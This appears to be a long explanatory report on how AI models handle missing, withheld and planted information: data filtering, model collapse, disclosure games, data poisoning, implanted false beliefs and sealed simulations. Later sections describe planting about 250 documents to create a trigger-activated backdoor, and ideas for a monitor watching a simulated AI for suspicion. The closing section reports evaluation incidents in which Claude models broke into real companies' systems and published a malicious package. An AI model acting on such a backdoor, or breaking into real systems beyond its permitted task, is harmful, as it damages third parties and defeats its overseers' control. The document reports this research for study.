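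In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number for that animal or object. They did this most often when a part was missing, as in an image of a three-legged dog. An AI that has to notice a missing guard plate in a photograph could make the same mistake.

These figures come from models answering without extended reasoning. Turning it on for four of the open models raised accuracy on altered images by 3.8 points on average, and telling models that some pictures had been edited helped about as much. An earlier paper, *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), tested models on altered images of familiar animals, logos, flags and board games, and on optical illusions and patterned grids. The results were worse, with five leading models averaging 17% accuracy even though three of them reasoned before answering. GPT-5 and Grok-4 behaved much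 the same way.

The necessary information does get into the models. Vo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could read the number of legs with 95% accuracy from the part of the model that processes images. The loss happens later, when strong expectations override what the image shows. These tests therefore measure something slightly different from the gaps in captions, and neither study reran the 2026 caption benchmarks on the newest models. The evidence on negation is more direct. In *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models*, Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues (2026) still describe a systematic preference for captions that say something is present. They built a test in seven languages and found that one proposed fix helped much more in some than in others.

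### Groups that outsiders describe

Nearly everybody makes the omissions described so far, but coverage also varies between groups. Some groups write a lot about themselves, while others appear mainly in what visitors, missionaries or scholars wrote about them. Visitors tend to record what seems different to them, and may never mention the shopping lists and tax records that make up most of a society's writing.

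*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) looked for signs of this in what language models know about 300 writing systems. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 each answered ten yes-or-no questions about every system, such as whether people write it from right to left. Their accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 81.5%. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions. If their errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, this would have happened about five times.

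In 137 of these cases, the models claimed a feature that the writing system lacks according to Fukui's database, and 75 of those claims concerned religious use. For example, all four models classed the Thaana script of the Maldives as religious, although the database lists it as mainly administrative. Fukui's explanation is that the web has many descriptions of sacred texts in unfamiliar scripts but few of the scripts' everyday use, so models learn to associate unfamiliar scripts with sacred texts.

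The study did not measure who wrote the training text, so this explanation is plausible but untested. Some of the answers counted as errors are also debatable. Fukui concedes that a historian of religion could reasonably class Mongolian and Manchu as religious scripts, since people copied Buddhist texts in both. Without the religion question, 97 shared errors remain, and 62 of them still add a feature that isn't there. Some questions are also harder than others, which would produce shared errors even without a common bias.

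The gaps in coverage are easier to establish. Fukui could find comparable text for only 45 of the 300 systems, and 12 of those had no usable Wikipedia paragraphs. Fukui had to leave out several living scripts because their communities write online in Latin or Cyrillic letters. More text from the wider web would help such groups little, because most of it would come from the same outsiders.

### How rare cases disappear

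Rare cases face a further risk when models learn from text that other models wrote. Suppose the factory has an archive of 1,000 fault notes, and only one describes a leaking seal. An AI learns the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new notes by drawing faults at random in those proportions. The next AI learns only from the new notes, and so on. The chance that the leak is missing from the first new set is:

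(1 − 1/1,000)^1,000 = 37%

After ten rounds, the chance that the leak has disappeared from the notes is about 84%. Once it has disappeared it can't come back, because no later AI reads about it. A fault that appears in 100 of the original notes will almost certainly survive all ten rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small language model on its predecessor's output and found that improbable content disappeared first. Keeping a tenth of the original human text in every round greatly reduced the damage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers normally keep the old text when they add new text, and that errors then stay bounded no matter how many rounds follow.

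*Strong Model Collapse* (2025), by Dohmatob and colleagues, is less reassuring. In its mathematical model, enlarging the dataset can eventually stop improving the result if even a small fixed share of it is synthetic. Both findings can hold because errors can stay within a limit without continuing to fall.

How human data is added to the training mix matters. If the factory keeps all the original notes, the leak stays in the training data for good. If each round combines 900 model-written notes with 100 fresh ones from inspectors, the leak will make up one note in 1,000 on average over the long run, but it will be missing from about two-thirds of the rounds. Human notes also can't restore what the inspectors thought too obvious to write down, and a model that learned from them is likely to leave out the same things, as GPT-4 did with absence and time in its captions.

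### What silence can mean

The general statistical theory of missing data goes back to Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). Suppose the inspector reports on 600 of the 1,000 machines and 30 of those are faulty. Her reports are accurate, but the AI knows nothing about the other 400 machines. What it can conclude depends on why those reports are missing.

Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a report is the same for every machine, for example if a burst pipe ruined 400 forms at random. The 600 machines with reports are then a fair sample, and the best estimate of the fault rate is 30/600, or 5%.

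Data are missing at random, a confusing name, if the chance of a report depends only on things the AI can see. Perhaps the inspector prefers the new hall, and the AI has a list of each machine's age:

| | Machines | Reported on | Faulty among those | Estimated total of faulty machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 625 | 500 | 5 (1%) | 6.25 |
| Old | 375 | 100 | 25 (25%) | 93.75 |
| All | 1,000 | 600 | 30 (5%) | 100 |

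If machines of the same age are equally likely to be faulty whether or not she reported on them, the AI can take the fault rate among the machines she reported on in each age group and apply it to the whole group. The estimate doubles to 10%, the true figure, only because the AI now makes a different assumption about the machines she didn't report on.

Data are missing not at random if the chance that a fact is reported depends on the fact itself, even after the AI accounts for everything it can observe. For example, an inspector might not report a machine so badly broken that everyone on the floor already knows. Reporting bias and deliberate silence usually belong in this category. People describing a banana leave out "yellow" because the banana is yellow.

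The reports alone can't show whether the silence depends on the missing facts. The 400 unreported machines could all be sound or all be faulty, and the 600 reports would look exactly the same. Without further assumptions, the AI can state only the two extremes:

lowest fault rate = (30 + 0)/1,000 = 3%

highest fault rate = (30 + 400)/1,000 = 43%

The economist Charles Manski developed such worst-case bounds into a general method. The gap between the bounds, 40 percentage points, is exactly the share of machines without a report. Neither more intelligence nor a second look at the same 600 machines can narrow it. The 5% figure is correct only if a missing report is uninformative.

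Weaker assumptions can narrow the range without pretending to know the answer. If the AI is confident that unreported machines are at least as likely to be faulty as the others, the rate lies between 5% and 43%. If it also knows that sound machines are at most twice as likely to get a report as faulty ones, the upper limit falls sharply. With k for the ratio between the two chances, the fault rate is:

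30k / (30k + 570)

This gives 5% at k = 1 and 9.5% at k = 2. The true rate of 10% corresponds to a k of about 2.1, so a slightly wrong assumption about the inspector's habits would exclude the true rate.

An AI can sometimes learn those habits from the reports themselves. *Learning From What You Don't Observe* (2013) describes a medical diagnosis system that estimates how readily each patient mentions symptoms. If someone volunteers "no fever, no rash", the system infers that they tend to report normal findings as well as abnormal ones. Their not mentioning a cough is then weaker evidence that they don't have one than it would be from a patient who mentions only what is wrong.

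The same reasoning applies to inspectors. If one mentions 90% of faulty machines and only 10% of sound ones, a machine she doesn't mention has a 1.2% chance of being faulty, down from the usual 10%. If another mentions 90% of both, a machine she doesn't mention still has a 10% chance of being faulty, even though the entry for machine 417 is blank in both cases.

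## Deliberate withholding

A blank entry can be mildly reassuring, but if the inspector has a reason to hide faults, it should worry the AI.

Suppose an inspector's bonus shrinks with every fault she records. Everything she reports is true, but she leaves out 80% of the faulty machines. She also fails to report on 10% of the sound ones, for innocent reasons such as running out of time.

| | Reported | Not reported | Total |
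|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty machines | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Sound machines | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Total | 830 | 170 | 1,000 |

Of the 830 machines she reported on, 20 (2.4%) are faulty. An AI that treats these as a fair sample will predict about four faults among the other 170 machines, but there are 80, so a machine she doesn't mention has a 47% chance of being faulty. An AI with an accurate model of what she withholds could find four-fifths of all the faults by opening only those 170 machines, 17% of the total. It would get 0.30 bits per machine from her reports and silences together, more than the 0.214 bits from the honest inspector who works in good light but makes mistakes.

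However, the reports don't reveal her habits. The data are missing not at random, so the records fit any total from 20 to 190 faulty machines. To narrow this range, the AI needs outside knowledge, such as the terms of her bonus.

### Why hiding bad news can fail

An AI that doesn't know how often people withhold information can sometimes reason from their motives. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that withholding information can reveal what it was meant to hide when the listener can verify whatever the other person discloses.

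Suppose every machine has a condition between 0 and 100, with all values equally likely, and its foreman holds a certificate that states it. He can show the certificate or withhold it, but he can't forge one. He wants the AI to rate his machine as highly as possible.

If the AI gives every machine without a certificate the average rating of 50, any foreman whose machine is above 50 does better by showing its certificate. The AI can foresee this, so it lowers the rating for undisclosed machines to 25, the average of those that remain. Foremen with machines between 25 and 50 now gain by disclosing, which pushes the rating down to 12.5, and so on. In the end, only a foreman whose machine is at 0 has no reason to show its certificate. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, the AI learns the condition of every machine, even though no foreman wanted to give it bad news.

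The argument fails if the AI can't be sure that a foreman has a certificate. Suppose a quarter of them have none. Foremen whose machines are below 33 can then stay silent without revealing that they are hiding a certificate. Half of the silent foremen have no certificate, and their machines average 50. The other half are hiding certificates for machines that average 17, so the AI's best rating for the whole group is 33. The inspector can hide faults in the same way, because she also left blanks for 90 sound machines that she didn't get round to. If she had reported on all 90, the AI could infer a fault from every blank.

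Disclosure may also be a burden. If a foreman would give up 10 points of rating to avoid showing a certificate, machines below 20 stay hidden. The AI rates hidden machines at 10, so disclosing a machine at 20 would raise its rating by 10 points, just enough to offset the burden.

Finally, the AI may not account for deliberate withholding. If it keeps rating undisclosed machines at 50, any foreman with a machine below 50 can get it a higher rating by not disclosing it. The AI that estimated four faults among the inspector's 170 missing reports made this mistake. A factory can reduce the problem by making reports quick to file and asking for a reason whenever a report is missing.

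### Claims nobody can check

Most of what people tell an AI comes without proof. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk, meaning messages that the speaker can send without any direct penalty and that the listener can't verify. They found that if the speaker and the listener want somewhat different things, only coarse messages can be credible.

Suppose each machine needs between 0 and 100 hours of maintenance, and only its foreman knows how many. The AI's goal is to allot exactly what the machine needs, but the foreman wants 10 hours more than that. If the AI took his exact figures at face value, he would add 10 hours to each, and if it subtracted 10 to correct for this, he would add 20.

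He can still credibly say "light work" or "heavy work". Suppose he says "light" for anything below 30 hours, and the AI allots the average for each category, which is 15 or 65 hours. If a machine needs exactly 30 hours, he wants 40, which is 25 hours from either allotment, so he has no preference between them. He prefers 15 hours for an easier machine and 65 for a harder one, so he has no reason to report the wrong category.

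A foreman who wanted only 2 extra hours could credibly use up to five categories. If he wanted 25 or more, the AI could learn nothing about the machine from what he said. The conflict of interest limits how much he can convey, even though he could type any number. A more intelligent AI can't recover the lost detail, because he uses the same words for a machine that needs 35 hours and one that needs 95.

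### What developers remove from training data

Developers also withhold information from their own models by deleting text from the pretraining data, mainly to prevent misuse. If a model has learned how to make a weapon, later training can teach it to refuse to explain, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model (one whose internal numbers are public) can undo that training with little compute.

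In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove biology that might help someone create a biological threat. Their strict filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% to 9% of the total. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless.

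Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a small language model to score every document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then deleted those that scored above a threshold (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens instead of whole documents (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). They targeted medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field. An article on indoor farming, for example, could lose a remark about food poisoning and keep the rest.

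| | What the models lost | What they kept | When the missing text is in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Fell to chance on biothreat questions without listed options, and less far on multiple choice | No apparent loss outside biology | Answered well |
| Chen and colleagues | Fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on multiple-choice weapons questions (guessing gives 25%) | No significant loss in prose, code, maths or science | Not tested |
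| Rathi and Radford | Fell to about chance on two sets of medical exam questions | Slight loss in biology, none in other subjects | Not tested |

Anthropic describes its result as a 33% reduction, which is correct if only the score above guessing is counted (from 8.7 points to 5.8). The unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, so the test can't show how the filter would affect a model with a lot of it.

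Filters also make mistakes. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents written by a language model, and a large model given written instructions performed best. But when they used it as a second check on real training text, a model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on the unfiltered text. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones.

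Rathi and Radford measured the loss by how much training compute an unfiltered model needed to perform equally well. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they deleted whole documents instead of tokens, the fraction was about 1/30. Both filters had more effect on larger models.

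To test the models with text in the prompt, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions that were hard without a particular scientific abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well once they had the abstract, so the filter had removed facts but not the ability to use them. A search tool could therefore undo much of the filter's effect. Circuit breaking, a further training step that scrambles the model's internal activity when a forbidden topic comes up, prevented the model from using the abstract to answer. This defense also failed when the researchers first trained the model on biothreat text and then supplied the abstract.

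Training on biothreat text alone took longer to work, and the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that this much training would cost less than $100 in computing. Finding suitable text may be the greater obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the questions and documents they used cost over $200,000 to make, and that real instructions for a weapon would be harder to collect.

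How well filtering works also depends on what developers want to remove. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise scientific facts from a small share of documents, but need no precise knowledge to be insulting or to try to help with a harmful request.

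### Whether a model can work out what is missing

Deleting every statement of a fact may leave other evidence for it in the training data. In the standard demonstration, Treutlein and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between known cities and places with code names such as "City 50337". No document gave the real name of City 50337, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from it. Afterwards the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, name its country and describe its food.

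The model did this without writing out any reasoning. It did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the distances in its prompt instead of training it on them, so it had probably worked out the locations during training. In other tests, models inferred how biased a coin was from single tosses and identified a mathematical function from examples. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks given to both, but performance was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions.

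However, GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris in pretraining, and only the code name was new. It had to match the distances to a known city, which is much easier than discovering one that never appeared in its training data. In the factory, an AI might work out that "fault type 7" means a leaking seal if its training data describes seals elsewhere. If the developer had deleted every mention of seals, the AI would first have to come up with the idea of a seal.

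It also matters whether the missing fact can be inferred from other facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) uses an earlier distinction between arbitrary and systematic facts. That *The Shining* came out in 1977 is arbitrary, because nobody could deduce it. That 2.345754 is less than 8.754 is systematic, because anyone who understands decimals can work it out. The paper places scientific discoveries in between, since the known facts make some guesses plausible without settling which are true.

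In a more realistic test, Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein sequence models, then measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained on the filtered data improved 36% as much on viral proteins as those trained on the unfiltered data (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On other proteins, they improved 99% as much.

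So the models trained on filtered data learned something about viral proteins from the remaining ones, although the filter had left in non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. The gap between these models and those trained on unfiltered data still widened with model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster. Training the filtered models on the removed proteins almost entirely closed the gap and cost about $80 or less.

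*Under the Influence* (2026) reports that removing the text that supports a set of facts lowered models' accuracy on those facts by only 3.2 to 3.7 percentage points. The small drop is weak evidence that the models inferred the facts from the remaining text, because their accuracy on factual questions was low even with all the text and could not have fallen much. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as unresolved whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text that has passed a filter.

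People who discuss a secret indirectly also leave evidence. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) studies a game in which a player gives a short hint about a secret word, such as "rabbit" for "hat". A partner who knows the word must pick the hint out from decoys, and an outsider must guess the word from a list of up to 12. Language models played both roles.

On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, hints written by people scored 91 with the partner and 34 with the outsider. Hints by Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88 and 69. People were much better at keeping the secret, but their hints still helped the outsider considerably. The outsider had a short list of candidates, which an AI in a more realistic setting might not have.

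### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Developers of historical language models withhold information on a larger scale by trying to exclude everything written after a certain date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Such models could show whether an AI can make a discovery using only the knowledge that preceded it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has asked whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

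After seeing examples of Python code in its prompt, talkie has so far written only very simple programs. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests that it understood the idea of an inverse, but almost everything else it needed was in the examples.

The model also picked up information that was meant to be withheld, including parts of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced leaks of this kind in their own model to library records, which sometimes date a journal by the year of its first issue, so volumes from decades later passed the filter. Their model had learned about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 this way.

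Even under generous marking, none of the tested models recalled more than 0.9% of events after its cutoff. The model with that score, a version of talkie, recalled 53% of earlier events by the same standard, so the withholding had mostly worked. But when a model produces a fact its developers tried to withhold, they should look for a leak before concluding that the model inferred it.

Telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff is not an adequate substitute. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this doesn't reliably suppress later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally connected to the question. For example, a model might avoid mentioning a war but still give advice that makes sense only because the war happened.

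### A sealed virtual world

A more radical proposal is to raise an AI inside a simulated world and give it no knowledge of ours. Information would enter once, when the builders created the simulation. After that it would only flow out, as the builders watched what the inhabitants did and thought. Supporters say that, unlike the aliens in Yudkowsky's story, nobody would send the inhabitants messages. They compare the inhabitants' position to ours, since we might also live in a simulation and would have little chance of learning what lies outside it.

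Critics reply that flaws would reveal the simulation. To look undesigned, a world would have to develop from very simple rules, and simulating its whole history up to the rise of a civilisation would take far too much computing. The builders would have to start partway through that history or approximate the physics, and an inhabitant much more intelligent than they are might notice the inconsistencies.

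Supporters answer that the inhabitants would never have seen unsimulated physics, so they would have nothing to compare their own with. Supporters also suggest keeping the inhabitants' intelligence near human level and having a separate AI watch for bugs and signs of suspicion.

Nobody has built a world like this, so neither side has direct evidence. But any simulation carries some information about the people who made it, and such traces easily survive in models trained on historical texts. Luo and colleagues mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". That model could not use the clue, but a much more capable one might treat it as evidence about who had prepared its training data.

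The isolation would also make the AI less useful. An AI that has never heard of our factories can't plan repairs for one. The builders could disguise real problems as events in the simulation, but the inhabitants would then learn something about our world from each problem.

### What ignorance costs

A model may still answer questions about a subject that its developers withheld from its training data. Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. With token filtering, the answers were about four times less relevant and coherent than those of an unfiltered model, and about ten times less correct. Some were obvious nonsense, with the word "bacteria" repeated over and over. Others were false but read well, which makes them more dangerous because a user might believe them. One called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer or heart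 disease.

Uzunoglu and colleagues calculated how many false statements a model must make if it tries to guess unknown truths. If its plausible guesses are true with an average probability of p, then:

expected true guesses / expected false guesses = p / (1 − p)

The model makes one false guess for every true one at p = 0.5, and nine for every true one at p = 0.1. These figures include everything the model asserts, so a model that labelled its guesses would mislead people much less.

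In the factory example, suppose the developer has deleted every note about leaking seals. If a mechanic asks about a puddle under machine 417, the AI will choose among the causes that remain in its records. It may assign a very high probability to condensation, because condensation explains every puddle in those records. Like the misspecified learner described earlier, the AI cannot reach the true explanation because it is not among the causes it considers.

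Developers can reduce this drawback by training the model to refuse questions about the withheld subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained with tokens removed refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. They think it only had to tell unfamiliar material from familiar. For the same reason, it had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease, so developers couldn't easily make it discuss one and refuse the other. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

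Withholding text is most useful when the subject has clear boundaries, the missing text is hard to find, and the model has learned to say that it doesn't know. It is much less useful for a model that can search the web. Rathi and Radford suggest that developers of closed models could give the public a filtered model and trusted users the full one.

If a developer adds a note to the archive that some fault types are missing, the AI can give the mechanic an honest and useful answer, "possibly something I have no records of". But the AI also learns that somebody removed those records on purpose, and a capable AI could start looking for the reason.

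## Deliberately false information

Somebody could add notes that blame each puddle on condensation instead of deleting every note about leaking seals. The mechanic who asks about the puddle under machine 417 would then get a wrong answer backed by plenty of apparent evidence, with no gap in the records to alert the AI. Outsiders can plant such falsehoods in training data, and developers sometimes implant them in their own models on purpose. In 2026, developers also found that they had misinformed several models by mistake and that those models had then broken into real companies' systems.

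### How far a few liars can move an estimate

In *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964), the statistician Peter Huber described data in which most reports are honest and the rest could be anything:

all reports = (1 − ε) × honest reports + ε × arbitrary reports

Here ε is the share of arbitrary reports, and the AI isn't told which ones they are. The model covers broken instruments, typing errors and deliberate lies, because it puts no limit on what those reports contain.

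Suppose 100 people report the length of the crack in machine 417. Honest measurements follow a bell curve with an average of 20 mm and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 5 mm. But ten of the people work for a firm that sells new housings. If those ten all report 1,000 mm, the mean of the reports rises to 118 mm. If they all report a kilometre, it rises to about 100 metres. A single liar could raise the mean just as much by reporting a large enough number.

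The median, which is the middle value when the reports are in order of size, hardly moves. Ten false reports at the top of the list push the middle up by five places, to about 20.7 mm, whether they say 100 mm or a kilometre. For a given spread of honest measurements, the largest possible shift depends only on the share of liars:

| Share of false reports | Largest shift of the median |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 mm |
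| 25% | 2.2 mm |
| 40% | 4.8 mm |
| 49% | 10.3 mm |
| 50% or more | no limit |

No method can remove the remaining 0.7 mm of error. Honest measurements might average 20.0 mm for one crack and 21.4 mm for another. Liars can report lengths slightly too long for the first and slightly too short for the second, in proportions that make the overall mix of reports identical. An AI that answers 20.7 mm is wrong by 0.7 mm in both cases, and any other answer is worse in one of them. More reports with the same share of lies wouldn't help, and neither would a more intelligent AI, because none of the false figures looks odd.

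Yes-or-no reports have no extreme values to discount. If the answer is "faulty" in 20% of reports and up to 10% of all reports are lies, the share of "faulty" answers among the honest reports could be anywhere from 11% to 22%.

An AI usually estimates many quantities at once, so the errors that liars cause can add up. If the same ten people lie about the cracks in 1,000 machines, taking the median for each crack can leave an error of 0.7 mm on every one. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas et al., 2016) shows that an efficient program can keep the total error (the square root of the sum of the squared errors) from growing with the number of quantities. The program looks for reports that are odd in the same direction across many quantities.

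### A fixed number of planted documents

Earlier research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants text in a model's training data, assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. On that assumption, a few hundred false documents should not be enough to corrupt a large language model, because they are a tiny fraction of its training data.

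In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The model was meant to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

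The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. The number of planted documents also mattered much more than their share when Souly and colleagues made a model switch from English to German, and when they used fine-tuning to make one comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

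Huber's formula may explain why the extra clean text gave so little protection. Among documents that contain the trigger, ε is 100% because the attacker wrote all of them, and clean text about other things doesn't contradict them.

For the same reason, the result doesn't show that 250 documents can change what a model learns about the world. A model that produces gibberish after a trigger hasn't learned anything false about machines or medicine. If someone planted 250 false notes that machine 417 is sound, their effect would probably depend on how many true notes about the machine are in the archive and, as Krestnikov's experiments with false rules suggest, on whether the false notes agree with one another.

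Alber and colleagues came closer to testing false beliefs in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation, about six times the planted share in Souly and colleagues' largest models. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as uncorrupted ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a developer relying on those benchmarks would have missed the change.

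### False pages and chatbot answers

Chatbots that search the web can also pick up falsehoods while answering. In 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their answers. Some questions were neutral, but others assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it.

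Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). Four chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of their answers and referred to Kremlin-linked sites in 8%, often with a warning that the source was disputed. Most of these references were on subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame gaps in the available information more than successful manipulation of the models.

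The two audits used different questions, so the gap between 5% and a third doesn't show that chatbots improved. Neither audit can fully separate what a chatbot learned in training from what it had just found online. Still, the pattern Alyukov and colleagues describe fits the explanation for backdoors. The Pravda network's pages are a tiny share of the web, but they may be nearly all that a search returns on an obscure rumour.

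### Beliefs that developers implant

Developers have their own reasons for giving a model false beliefs. A plausible falsehood could replace dangerous knowledge that a filter failed to remove. A model might also behave more naturally in a safety test if it believed it was in ordinary use.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to implant a false claim in a model. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that Claude wrote for each claim. The second was a direct edit of the model's internal numbers linked to a particular fact. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, in which a language model wrote articles, textbook passages and papers from an imaginary world where the claim is true. The researchers trained the target model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

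They used 24 claims, mostly with Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Some claims were easy to accept, such as an invented news event from after the model's training data ended. Others contained subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most blatant included a law of gravity in which force falls with the cube of distance instead of the square.

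A model might merely repeat a claim when asked about it, so Slocum and colleagues tested how deep the belief went. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also told it to question its beliefs, asked it to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. They used simple classifiers to check whether the model's internal activity for the claim resembled its activity for true statements.

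The direct edits did poorly on nearly every test. Prompting changed the model's work on related tasks, but the model often abandoned the false claim under pressure, and its internal activity distinguished the claim from genuine knowledge. Training on synthetic documents usually passed all the tests, and some of the trained models tried to convince their opponent of the claim by citing details from the imaginary world. Longer reasoning didn't reliably lead a model to reject the claim.

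The method worked less well for blatant falsehoods. The model with the false law of gravity used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text, so whether it "believed" the law depended on the task.

When the researchers told a trained model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should rely on common sense, its belief in plausible claims fell only slightly. This is probably because the warning doesn't identify the false belief, so the model has to find it using the knowledge that the training altered. A baking temperature of 450°F conflicts with little else that the model has learned, especially after thousands of articles have explained the reasons for it, whereas an inverse cube law conflicts with most of the physics it has learned.

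Labelling the training documents as false might have a similar weakness. Earlier research that Slocum and colleagues cite suggests that, when training data conflict, models favour the claim they see more often, and a document with "false" at the top still repeats the claim throughout. The research also suggests that models favour sources that look trustworthy, so a label could still help.

### False facts in the prompt

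Instilling false beliefs with synthetic documents requires a new round of training for each set of beliefs. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes an attempt to train a single model to believe whatever fact a developer put in a marked section of its prompt.

Without this training, their main model, Qwen3-8B, kept the claim separate from its own knowledge. It sometimes went along with a false fact, but it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. The researchers also used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal activity into likely words. When the model processed an answer that took the false fact for granted, words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the lens's output much more than usual.

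Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in the marked section before each document. They tested the model on facts it had not been trained on, and counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The lens no longer showed more words about falsehood for false facts than for true ones.

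These beliefs were shallower than beliefs learned from synthetic documents about a single fact. The model abandoned them more often when a user pushed back, and for events after its training data ended, it still tended to name the prompt as its source. The test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on two public datasets. However, the model remained better at telling real things from invented ones than models that had learned one false fact from thousands of documents.

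Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without naming its source. This raised the rate on several tests, but they point out that it also made the rate less trustworthy, because a model can learn to stop mentioning the prompt without coming to believe its contents.

The original model's tendency to name its source is useful in ordinary work. An AI that reasons from "the manager says that machine 417 is sound" can drop the claim when oil pours out of the machine, while one that has absorbed the claim as background knowledge may look for another explanation of the oil.

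### Told that there was no internet

Developers can also put a falsehood in a prompt without realising it. In 2026, Anthropic ran capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts given to the Claude models described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but some of the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

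Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) reports the findings of a review of 141,006 runs. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and it extracted data from the company's systems. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, where 15 real systems installed it, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems. An internal research model lost contact with its target, searched for alternatives online and broke into another organisation's application.

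In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. They believed this because the prompts had stated that the models were offline. Such exercises often contain realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance isn't clear evidence that it is real. The company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

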